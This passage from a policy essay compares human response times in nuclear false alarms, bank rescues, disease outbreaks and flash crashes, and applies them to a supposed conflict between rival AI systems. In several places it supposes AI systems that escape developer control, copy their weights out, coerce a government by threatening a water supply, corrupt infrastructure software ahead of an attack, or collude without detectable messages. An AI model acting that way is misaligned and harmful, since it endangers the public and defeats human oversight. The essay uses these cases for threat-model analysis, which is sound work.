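Lawmakers have begun to limit how long AI companies can take to report dangerous incidents. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit from 1 January 2027.

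The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which many of the leading developers have signed, gives more exact limits for the first report:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious security breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the developer's computers
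- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to people, property or the environment

The reporting deadline could determine whether a response is in time. In the earlier example of a broken alliance, humans needed six days to agree on an offer and deliver it. If they learned of the break from a report that arrived after 15 days, the response would take 21 days in total. It would take nine days with a 72-hour report and seven with a 24-hour report. Only the two shorter deadlines would let them respond within a 15.3-day window.

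Each of these periods starts only when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe that it happened. None of these rules makes a conflict between two AI systems reportable in itself. Once a system has escaped its developer's control, the developer may know no more about it than anyone else. Reports from electricity companies, data centres and chip plants might then be more useful, since a rival system would still need power, computing capacity and chips.

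Making rules takes far longer than filing a report. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may therefore choose rules that do not work, while those that wait for better evidence may leave people unprotected. A government that saw an opportunity in a rivalry between AI systems would almost certainly have to act under the laws it already had.

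### What the fast responses had in common

In the fastest cases, officials already had the legal power to act. The clearest comparison is between the Federal Reserve's loan to AIG and the bank rescue law, because they involved the same crisis and many of the same people. The loan took a day, while the law took 18 days to pass, and no bank had received money by then. Regulators protected all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank under a law that dated from 1991.

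Few people had to agree. Kennedy consulted about a dozen advisers but made the final decision himself. The deposit guarantee needed the support of two small boards and the Treasury secretary, who had to consult the president. The bank rescue law needed majorities in both houses of Congress and failed at the first attempt. Formal rules only partly explain how fast institutions respond. *Time to React* draws on interviews with 50 ambassadors at four international organisations, including the European Union and the African Union. It concludes that unspoken rules and personal networks among the diplomats determine how fast each organisation sets up a peace operation. Wealth and military capability can strengthen an operation but do not explain how fast it is set up.

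Officials also used tools they had used before. American regulators routinely close failing banks on a Friday and reopen them under new control on Monday. Thailand and health workers across the border in Myanmar prepared for cholera by training together and agreeing on how to share information. Global Health NOW reports that after two people died of the disease in Myanmar in December 2024, Thai officials began to respond before any cases appeared in Thailand. When a patient with cholera symptoms reached a health centre in South Sudan that month, the health ministry had a team and flexible funding ready. The outbreak ended after six confirmed cases.

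The 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) summarises studies of 1,680 outbreaks, including the Thai ones. Shortages of supplies, transport, funding or laboratory capacity still slowed responses in three of the five countries, and poor coordination between agencies or levels of government slowed them in three. A response to rival AI systems might involve intelligence services, electricity companies, armed forces and several foreign governments, few of which have practised together.

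Finally, the signal was hard to mistake. Tanks had crossed a border, a bank was losing billions of dollars an hour, or photographs showed missiles that the Soviet government had denied sending. Governments can pass laws, appoint a small group of decision-makers and hold exercises before an opening appears, but they have much less control over how clear the signal will be. An open conflict between AI systems might be as obvious as an invasion, but a broken alliance between them could be as hard to recognize as the first pneumonia cases in Wuhan.

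### When haste makes a decision worse

Robert Kennedy judged that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier, which fits what happened on the first day of the missile crisis. On 16 October, the president and most of his advisers expected to bomb the missile sites. Over the next few days they found serious objections. The air force could not promise to destroy every missile, and an attack would kill Soviet soldiers and might lead Moscow to retaliate against West Berlin. A blockade would give the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, a chance to back down.

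After five more days of discussion, the advisers still did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons, or that there were about four times as many Soviet troops on the island as the CIA had estimated. But the discussion led Kennedy to choose an option that was less dangerous if his information was wrong, and that he could follow with an attack if it failed.

Robert Kennedy's account is weaker evidence than a comparison of many fast and slow decisions would be, because he was describing a hypothetical decision and had helped to steer the group away from bombing. More general research gives it some support. Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, studied 300 crises between 1963 and 2019. They cite evidence that crises may be most likely to escalate in their early stages, because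 neither side yet knows how the other will interpret its actions. Leaders are also under much greater stress then. Humans who rushed to support one AI system against another would have to act during this stage, facing an opponent whose reactions they understood even less.

The danger comes mainly from hurrying the decision itself. Noticing a problem sooner leaves more time to think about it and has other benefits. For example, Resolve to Save Lives' *The 7-1-7 target* cites a study that links faster detection of outbreaks to fewer cases and deaths. Suppose humans have 15 days to respond to a problem, and noticing it takes eight and acting takes three. That leaves four days to decide. If better monitoring cuts the time to notice to two days, they have ten days to decide, and they can use the extra six to find out each AI system's goals and what could go wrong.

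When time is too short for that, it helps if officials choose something they can change later. In September 2008, the American government asked Congress for money to buy bad mortgage investments from banks. By mid-October, it had decided that buying shares in the banks would work better, and the law was broad enough to allow this. A utility that hurriedly agrees to supply an AI system with electricity can keep control of the switch and renew the agreement daily, whereas a government that hands over a chip factory may not get it back.

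## Nuclear false alarms and decisions made in minutes

Kennedy's advisers had several days to improve on their first idea, but a warning of nuclear attack could leave an American president less than ten minutes to decide how to respond. The United States has therefore made almost every step of its response as fast as possible, and false alarms have tested this system. It has also built forces that can survive an attack, so a president has less need to decide quickly.

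### From a missile launch to a president's order

The time pressure is greatest under launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles in response to sensor reports of an attack, before any warhead lands. The United States keeps this option mainly for its land-based missiles, because they sit in silos and cannot move out of the way. Missiles from Russian territory could arrive in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the American coast in about half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

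*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how the American system would respond. With a flight time of 30 minutes, the timetable is roughly as follows.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| Under 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines |
| The next few | Warning crews tell their commanders how confident they are; senior officers join a call and may bring in the president |
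| About 10 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight |
| 10 to 23 | Advisers explain the options and the president decides |
| 23 | Last moment for an order that saves the land-based missiles |
| 30 | The first warheads land |

The deadline at minute 23 comes from a 1975 report by the research organisation RAND, one of the declassified documents posted by the National Security Archive (2019). RAND estimated that American missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Sending the order takes about one of those minutes. The president reads out a code to prove their identity, and the Pentagon's command centre broadcasts an encrypted message of about 150 characters. Nobody can recall a missile after launch, and land-based missiles can fire two minutes after the order arrives. Submarines need about 15 minutes according to Knight-Boyle, or 12 according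 to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

If the attack came from nearby submarines, the same seven minutes would leave only eight for detection, assessment and decision together.

Experts disagree about how much of the half-hour the president would have to make a decision. Knight-Boyle reports estimates of less than ten minutes. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the system, put it at ten minutes at most, according to The Japan Times (2017). Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, because finding out whether the attack is real takes up so much of the time. President Reagan wrote of having "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope".

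The system is this fast because officials have prepared nearly everything in advance. Planners keep a book of attack options up to date, and an officer carries it wherever the president goes. Only the president's decision remains, and officials cannot shorten it much further through preparation without handing it to someone or something else.

### Four false alarms

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, computers at three American command centres showed a massive Soviet attack, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts. A technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape into a computer at NORAD, the American-Canadian command that watches for missiles. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked with the radar sites, which had detected nothing, and the alarm was over in about six minutes. The Union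 of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that some people doubted the warning from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

The next alarms, in June 1980, are much better documented. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs them from declassified records in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. By 2:27 the duty officer had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. At 2:28 NORAD reported that no sensor had detected a launch. The crews soon shut down the engines but stayed on board.

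At 2:31 the same screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and at 2:37 a screen at the Pentagon showed 200 from submarines. The Pentagon called a conference at 2:39. NORAD judged the information false a minute later, yet at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer raised the conference to a level that could include the country's most senior military officer. A command plane took off in the Pacific. Strategic Air Command ended its alert at 2:58, 33 minutes after the first reading, by which time real missiles from Russia would already have landed.

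It was probably on this night that an aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report an attack. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned from another call that it was a false alarm.

The cause was a faulty computer chip worth 47 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, to show that the line was working. The chip put the digit 2 into some of these messages at random. It did so again on the afternoon of 6 June, after engineers had restored the same computer setup to look for the fault. NORAD formally denied an attack within about four minutes, but bomber crews had already started their engines again, and Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert.

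At about 12:15 a.m. on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported the launch of one American missile, followed by four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he did not trust the new satellite system. Ground radars detected nothing, and Petrov recalled that it took 23 minutes to be certain. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had probably triggered the alarm.

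Early on 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It carried instruments for studying the northern lights, but it resembled an American submarine missile, and the operators could not rule out an attempt to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norway had given notice weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. President Yeltsin opened the briefcase used for nuclear orders and consulted his military chiefs. After several minutes it was clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and satellites showed no launches from American missile fields. Some analysts doubt that the danger was as great as Yeltsin later suggested.

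### What stopped the alarms

Only the 1983 case depended on one person's judgement, and even that case did so less than is usually claimed. The computer had automatically sent the alarm up the chain, and Petrov insisted that it was wrong. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the popular but mistaken version in which he chose not to alert his superiors. At least three more command centres would have assessed the alarm after his. Soviet forces were also organised to retaliate after an attack, so a satellite alarm alone would at most have led the General Staff to issue a preliminary command. Petrov still showed courage, since he could not know what others would do if he confirmed the attack.

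A second source of information settled the other cases. In 1979 and 1980, data from the radars and satellites contradicted the command centres' screens. In 1995, the second source was the rocket's path and the lack of activity at American missile fields. The United States now formally requires two kinds of sensor that use different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, to both detect an attack before officials treat it as a real threat.

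The value of a second sensor depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose satellites give a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and detect 99 per cent of real attacks. In calm times, when the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million, an alarm has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. In a severe crisis, when the daily chance is one in 1,000, that rises to about 50 per cent. If radars that also detect 99 per cent of attacks then show nothing, it falls to about 1 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest why staff could dismiss the 1979 alarm so easily, and why the same tape might have been far more dangerous during the Cuban missile crisis.

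The second source must also be independent. In June 1980, the same chip was feeding screens at several command centres, so when they showed missiles, one screen might have seemed to confirm another. Their counts differed, however. On 6 June one centre's screen showed 2,000 missiles, another's 2,020 and a third's only six. A government watching rival AI systems could be similarly misled if three agencies relied on the same compromised data centre.

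The day after the second June alarm, the defence secretary told Carter to expect more false alerts but to trust "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Podvig is less reassured, because operators gave great weight to a screen of random numbers when direct data from satellites and radars showed no attack. They did so because their checklists required it. Podvig finds no reasonable explanation for the second, higher-level conference on 3 June.

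All four alarms ended without a launch, but that is weak evidence that the system was safe. If each alarm had carried a 10 per cent chance of war, all four would still have ended peacefully about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The record is also incomplete. Before June 1980, NORAD did not record false signals caused by its own equipment, although it estimated that there were two or three a year. Russian records are mostly secret. Any surviving record will also tend to make the system look safer than it was, because if one of these alarms had led to a full nuclear war, there might be few historians left to document it.

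### The dispute over launch on warning

The most careful defence of a rapid launch option is *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) argue that the option deters Russia in two ways. Russia cannot count on destroying US land-based missiles on the ground, so a surprise attack looks less promising. And a president with only minutes to choose might respond with hundreds of weapons, which makes the outcome harder for Moscow to predict and control.

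Chambers and colleagues consider a launch on a false alarm extremely unlikely. They point out that officials identified every past false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons. They worry more about a real conflict in which a hurried president misjudges what the enemy intends or how it will respond.

Critics answer that the United States does not need to hurry. Its missile submarines are very hard to find at sea, so they could retaliate even if an attack destroyed every silo. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina argue in their book *The Button* that current policy pushes a president towards launching, because the missiles are on high alert and the president may feel forced to use them before they are destroyed. Officials in the Carter administration objected more mildly that a president could decide within minutes but should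 not have to. Blair and other critics want the United States to give up the option altogether, and some strategists would scrap the land-based missiles too.

Chambers and colleagues agree that the submarines are highly survivable, and note that American policy has long been not to rely on launch on warning. They think the pressure to launch would be high only in a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed, which they consider extremely improbable. The two sides mainly disagree about whether keeping the option to launch on warning deters Russia enough to justify the risk of a mistake. Neither the deterrent effect nor the risk is known. But Russia would have to expect retaliation from the submarines in any case, so the extra deterrence is probably small, while a mistaken launch could kill many millions of people.

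### AI in nuclear command

AI could help officials reject a false alarm sooner. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that would compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect a failing sensor. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. In September 2026 a Pentagon office announced plans for AI that would combine data from satellites, radar and other intelligence. But a system that detects launches well may still be poor at judging whether a launch is an attack, which depends partly on politics.

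American commanders and some outside experts give different accounts of how far the US military has adopted AI for nuclear operations. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, found that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses a lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. These accounts could both be true if Strategic Command uses AI mainly to analyse data and not to recommend a launch.

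In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. American officials believe that China is building the sensors and procedures for a form of launch on warning, which would give its leaders less time to exercise that control.

Russia was not a party to the 2024 statement, and its policy on AI is harder to establish. It inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass on a launch order if an attack killed the country's leaders, a form of authority delegated in advance. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in early 2026, so the two countries have lost a regular reason to discuss such risks.

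The agreement between Washington and Beijing leaves most practical questions open. As the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues, human control is still a broad principle that needs operational safeguards. A president who has three minutes to approve an AI system's assessment is formally in control but may have no way to check it. Keating cites a case, reported in September 2026, in which AI gave the US military false intelligence during the war with Iran despite human supervision. In the alarm of 3 June 1980, staff could telephone NORAD and ask what the sensors showed. Podvig warns that such a call might not establish whether an alarm was real if NORAD's own assessment came from software that nobody there understood.

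Greater automation also has defenders. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. In principle, an enemy might take a threat more seriously if no human could back down from it. But removing human control would also remove the delay in which people discovered the errors of 1979 and 1980.

### Making delay affordable

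Submarines give a president far more time to decide on retaliation than better briefings or faster communications could. A patrol lasts about 70 days, so a president could in principle wait weeks before ordering it. Better briefings might save two or three minutes, and faster communications could save at most the one minute it takes to send the order.

The Soviet case supports this conclusion, since forces prepared to absorb an attack made the 1983 alarm less dangerous. But the United States has had missile submarines since 1960 and still prepares to decide in minutes. Leaders may still decide quickly when their forces allow them to wait, especially if other weapons are vulnerable and officers have practised a rapid response for decades. The leader or a successor must also survive and be able to communicate with the submarines, so Chambers and colleagues recommend protecting communications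 as well as weapons.

Even then, if Russia used a few nuclear weapons in a regional war, the president might have to respond within hours or days to prevent further strikes or keep an alliance together. Submarines would not remove that pressure, because it would come from events on the battlefield and not from the danger of losing US weapons.

For humans facing rival AI systems, the equivalent of a submarine would be anything essential that still worked after the systems attacked. Suppose system C threatens to shut down a region's water supply unless the government helps it against D within an hour. If the region depends on C's software, the government has only that hour to decide whether C is bluffing and which system is more dangerous. It would have up to 30 days if engineers could run the pumps by hand for that long. Food stocks, independent power stations and communications that do not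 pass through AI-controlled networks would give similar protection.

This protection helps more against threats than with brief chances to bargain. A town with its own water can refuse C's ultimatum, but it will still lose its chance to bargain if C and D make peace that afternoon. However, a human group that can survive missing one chance has less reason to gamble on a doubtful one, and it may still have something to offer when the next one comes. For example, a utility with spare electricity can keep it for a later bargain, unless the rivals build their own generators first.

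Reserve supplies would also be harder to hide than submarines, which the ocean conceals even from an enemy that knows roughly how many there are. An AI system more capable than people might find the supplies in advance, or corrupt the software that controls them months before an attack. Waiting would then be dangerous, because officials would believe they had 30 days when they had none. They could reduce that risk by disconnecting a water network from outside software for a few days each year and having local engineers run it by hand.

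## Evidence from automated financial markets

A president judging a missile warning has minutes, but trading programs react to one another within thousandths of a second. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) cites an estimate that such programs handled 92 per cent of American share trading in 2019. Exchanges keep a timed record of every trade, so markets are the best-documented case of machines competing faster than people can respond. But the programs compete only for money, and people own both the programs and the exchanges.

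### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The E-mini trades only on the electronic platform of CME, a Chicago exchange company. Two regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, later analysed the trades of more than 15,000 accounts.

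At 2:32 p.m. New York time, when investors were already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts worth about 4.1 billion dollars. Its program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price. The sale took about 20 minutes, although the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

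The 9 per cent rule went wrong because volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. If they pass the same 1,000 contracts round ten times, they add 10,000 to recorded volume, so the program sells another 900, although no lasting buyer has appeared. In one 14-second stretch, the fast firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

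This could happen without any program malfunctioning. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 most active trading accounts, which normally accounted for about a third of trading volume, responded to price changes much as they had on the three previous days. But together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500. Once the sale exceeded what they would hold, they began to sell too.

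Duffy (2010), the head of CME, told a Senate committee that in the last part of the fall the price dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1 per cent, in about half a second. By 2:45:28, buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. A CME safeguard then halted trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. When the market reopened at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

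The five-second halt was too short for anyone to investigate the crash. It probably helped by giving other programs, and perhaps a few people already at their keyboards, time to offer to buy at the low price. The halt covered only CME's market. Over the next few minutes, some shares and funds lost nearly all their value, partly because many firms' programs had shut themselves down and left few buyers. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Most prices had recovered by 3:08, 36 minutes after the large sale began.

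The regulators published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and their full report on 1 October, after 148 days (SEC, 2010). That was almost 6,000 times as long as the crash itself. Even then, CME objected that the large sale had made up less than 9 per cent of trading while it lasted. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large fake orders on the day of the crash. The regulators' report had not mentioned those orders. Officials hoping to use a conflict between AI systems would not need such a complete explanation, but they would need to know quickly who was fighting and what each side lacked.

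### A faulty program and an unexplained swing

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, took 45 minutes to stop a fault even though it was in the firm's own computers. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician copied new software to only seven of the eight computers that sent the firm's orders to exchanges. The eighth still had a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003 and that no longer detected when it had bought enough shares. On 1 August 2012, a setting meant for the new software started the old program.

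Knight's computers turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The firm lost over $460 million, about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted, and outside investors had to rescue it within days.

Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that identified the error, but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw the unwanted shares piling up. They tried to find the cause while the program kept trading, and removed the new software from the seven computers where it was working, which started the old program on those computers as well. Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they left it running during a diagnosis they could have made after disconnecting it.

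The American government bond market had an even shorter crisis on 15 October 2014. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year bonds, meaning the annual return to a buyer, fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded. That is a very large move for this market, and no important news came out in those 12 minutes. The U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC studied the trading records for nine months. Their report, *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), identifies no single cause, but it shows that fast trading firms had reduced the size of their offers and that banks had for a time almost stopped offering bonds for sale.

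The trading platforms for the bonds themselves had no circuit breakers, which are rules that automatically halt activity when a measured threshold is crossed, but prices still recovered. This makes it less certain that the five-second halt ended the fall in 2010, since the E-mini might also have recovered without it. The timing still suggests that the halt ended the fall, because prices stopped falling as soon as trading resumed.

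### Price jumps too brief for human reaction

Much shorter episodes happen every day. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) argues that a system behaves differently once it is too fast for people to intervene. An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), describes 18,520 sudden jumps and crashes in American share prices between 2006 and 2011. In each one, the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 per cent in less than 1.5 seconds. By comparison, a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that her king is in checkmate.

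Johnson and colleagues explain the jumps with a model of crowding. Each program looks at the last m price movements, up or down, and chooses a strategy. The model has about 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. With N traders, the average number using each one is

N ÷ 2^(m+1).

Very fast programs have little time to consider the past, so m is small. If m is 3, there are 16 strategies, and 200 traders would average about 12 per strategy. Many of them therefore buy or sell at the same moment without planning to. If m is 9, there are 1,024 strategies, and few traders share one. Doubling the number of traders doubles the typical size of price swings in the crowded case, but increases it by only about 40 per cent in the uncrowded case.

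Later studies cast doubt on this as the usual cause. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single order caused most of the price change in at least 60 per cent of such events. Henrichs and colleagues found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, in a sample of 100 heavily traded shares from each year. But 444 of the 2021 events happened in American Airlines shares on one day, when a surge of buying forced investors who had bet against certain shares to buy them back. In both years, the gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen just before an event. Henrichs and colleagues think that many events begin when traders withdraw their offers, so that the next order moves the price sharply. They could not see all the offers, and do not rule out other causes.

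In a contest between AI systems, one side could similarly lose something valuable because no defender happened to be present, and outsiders might mistake the accident for a planned attack. Most brief price jumps do little harm, however. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* reports that about a dozen still occurred each day and that many traders had stopped tracking them. Opportunities that last less than a second are too short for humans to use, but they may also have little effect.

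### Forced selling and AI trading agents

Cryptocurrency exchanges had their largest recorded wave of forced selling on 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Many customers had borrowed to increase their bets. Someone with 10,000 dollars who borrows enough to hold 100,000 dollars of bitcoin loses the whole stake if the price falls by 10 per cent, so the exchange's software sells the bitcoin before that happens. These sales push the price down further, which triggers more forced sales. Bitcoin fell from about 122,000 dollars to about 105,000. Exchanges closed more than 19 billion dollars of bets within a day, according to the data company CoinGlass.

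News started this crash, but automatic rules made it worse, and no authority could halt all the exchanges together. Some exchanges closed customers' winning bets because the losers could not pay. Binance, the largest exchange, later compensated some users whose losses came from faulty prices on its platform. Exchanges in a market with many owners can therefore repair some of the damage afterwards, even if nobody can stop a crash in time.

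The programs in these episodes mostly followed fixed rules, whereas newer AI agents can plan. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by the economists Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein on how well-informed AI traders could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. In earlier simulations with Yan Ji, they found that trading programs could learn to collude without exchanging messages, each trading less aggressively so that profits stayed high for all of them. This is some evidence for the fear that AI systems could reconcile without sending messages that an intelligence service could intercept, though sharing profits is much simpler than dividing territory.

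Regulators have similar concerns. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks AI agents could amplify price swings if they all react in the same way (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, also raised the risk of collusion (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). In the United States, lawmakers questioned the SEC about investor protection after the brokerage Robinhood launched AI trading tools (Finder, 2026, *Is agentic trading safe?*). None of these warnings describes a crash that AI agents have already caused.

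### How circuit breakers work

American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, when share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day. They added the current rule for individual shares after the flash crash. The table compares several designs.

| Market | What triggers the halt | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| E-mini futures, 2010 | A chain of automatic orders would move the price more than 6 points | 5 seconds |
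| A large American company's shares | The price stays for 15 seconds at a limit, usually 5% from its recent average | 5 minutes |
| All American shares | The S&P 500 falls 7%, and again at 13% | 15 minutes |
| All American shares | The S&P 500 falls 20% | Rest of the day |
| All Chinese shares, January 2016 | The CSI 300 index falls 5% | 15 minutes |
| All Chinese shares, January 2016 | The CSI 300 index falls 7% | Rest of the day |

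The American market-wide halts need no human decision, and exchange managers cannot choose to keep trading during one. The 7 and 13 per cent halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes. People still have some discretion. The exchange that lists a share can extend a five-minute pause if buyers and sellers are still badly out of balance. The SEC can also suspend all trading on an exchange for up to 90 days unless the president objects.

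A halt works better if it covers linked markets. CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* (2023) describes a newer CME safeguard that pauses both a futures contract and its options, which are contracts to buy or sell the future at a set price. The options stay paused for a few seconds after the future resumes, so traders have a current futures price to use when pricing them.

### Evidence for and against the halts

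On 24 August 2015, trading halts in some markets caused confusion in others. American shares fell sharply at the opening, though not by enough to trigger a market-wide halt. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, and dealers could not tell what a basket was worth while some of its shares had no current price. Dealers withdrew or offered to trade much less, and some funds fell by more than a third although the shares they held had fallen far less.

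The market-wide halts did better in March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 caused four of them, on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. The third began one second after the market opened. Prices never reached the 13 per cent threshold on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market, but its members had helped to run the system they were judging, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts. Each halt gave people 15 minutes to think but could not remove the reason for selling, and the market kept falling until 23 March, when the Federal Reserve promised far larger support.

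China's circuit breaker lasted four trading days. It took effect on 4 January 2016. That afternoon the market fell by 5 per cent, which paused trading, and within minutes of reopening it reached the 7 per cent threshold that closed it for the day. On the morning of 7 January the same sequence closed the market in less than half an hour, including the 15-minute pause. Regulators suspended the rule that night.

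Economists call the likely cause the magnet effect. An investor who must sell today sells early for fear that trading will stop. Each early sale brings the threshold closer and gives the next investor more reason to hurry. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues derive this effect from a model in which investors expect the halt. The rule's existence alone makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely. China's design was especially vulnerable because its thresholds for a short pause and for closing the market for the day were only two percentage points apart, whereas the American thresholds are six or seven points apart.

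Researchers disagree about how strong the effect is in practice. Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz found that traders hurried to trade before the American halt of October 1997. The working group found no significant magnet effect in March 2020. The wider spacing could explain the difference between China and the United States in 2020, but so could the type of investor, since individuals did most of the trading in China.

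### Slowing markets on purpose

A speed bump, unlike an emergency circuit breaker, delays every order. IEX, an American exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second by sending them through about 38 miles of coiled cable. That gives the exchange's computer time to update its prices before a faster trader can exploit an old one. A person needs about a second to notice something and react, nearly 3,000 times longer than the delay, so the speed bump protects slower machines without giving people time to act.

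In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied brief gaps between the price of the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, and the price of a fund that tracks the same index. A trader who buys the cheaper one and sells the other makes an almost certain profit. The typical gap lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit from each gap stayed about the same. Firms' heavy spending on speed had only raised the speed needed to capture that profit.

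The proposed remedy is the batch auction. Instead of processing orders continuously, the exchange collects them for, say, a tenth of a second and then matches them at a single price. Traders in the same batch compete on price rather than speed. If one firm is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than another, its advantage matters only when news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second of a batch. That happens about one time in 1,000, so firms have little reason to pay for extra speed.

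Batch auctions are practical, since Taiwan's stock exchange ran one every few seconds for years. But in March 2020 it switched to continuous trading, partly to match other large markets. A slower exchange may lose business to faster ones unless they all slow down together. Any delay must also affect everyone equally, which is hard to achieve. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) charts the uneven delays before reports of trades on American exchanges reach the rest of the system. Trades that happened one after another sometimes became visible everywhere at once.

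### Which of these powers humans would have over rival AI systems

An exchange can halt trading because no trade exists until its computer has matched a buyer with a seller. Humans would have a similar power over rival AI systems that depended on a service people still ran, such as a power grid, a data cable or a payment system. A grid operator that supplied both sides' data centres could cut off both at once, but cutting off only one would amount to joining the other side. The systems could also continue elsewhere, as share trading did in 2010 while the E-mini was halted. Conflicts between armed machines raise the same fear, but they would be deadlier and there would be no exchange to halt them.

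Humans could cancel only some of the actions that rival AI systems might take. Exchanges were able to undo 20,000 trades because shares and money are entries in records, kept by firms that obey the exchange or the courts. If banks and land registries still worked, humans could reverse a payment or a sale between AI systems in the same way. But they could not rebuild a chip plant by changing a record, or remove from a system a secret it had copied from a rival.

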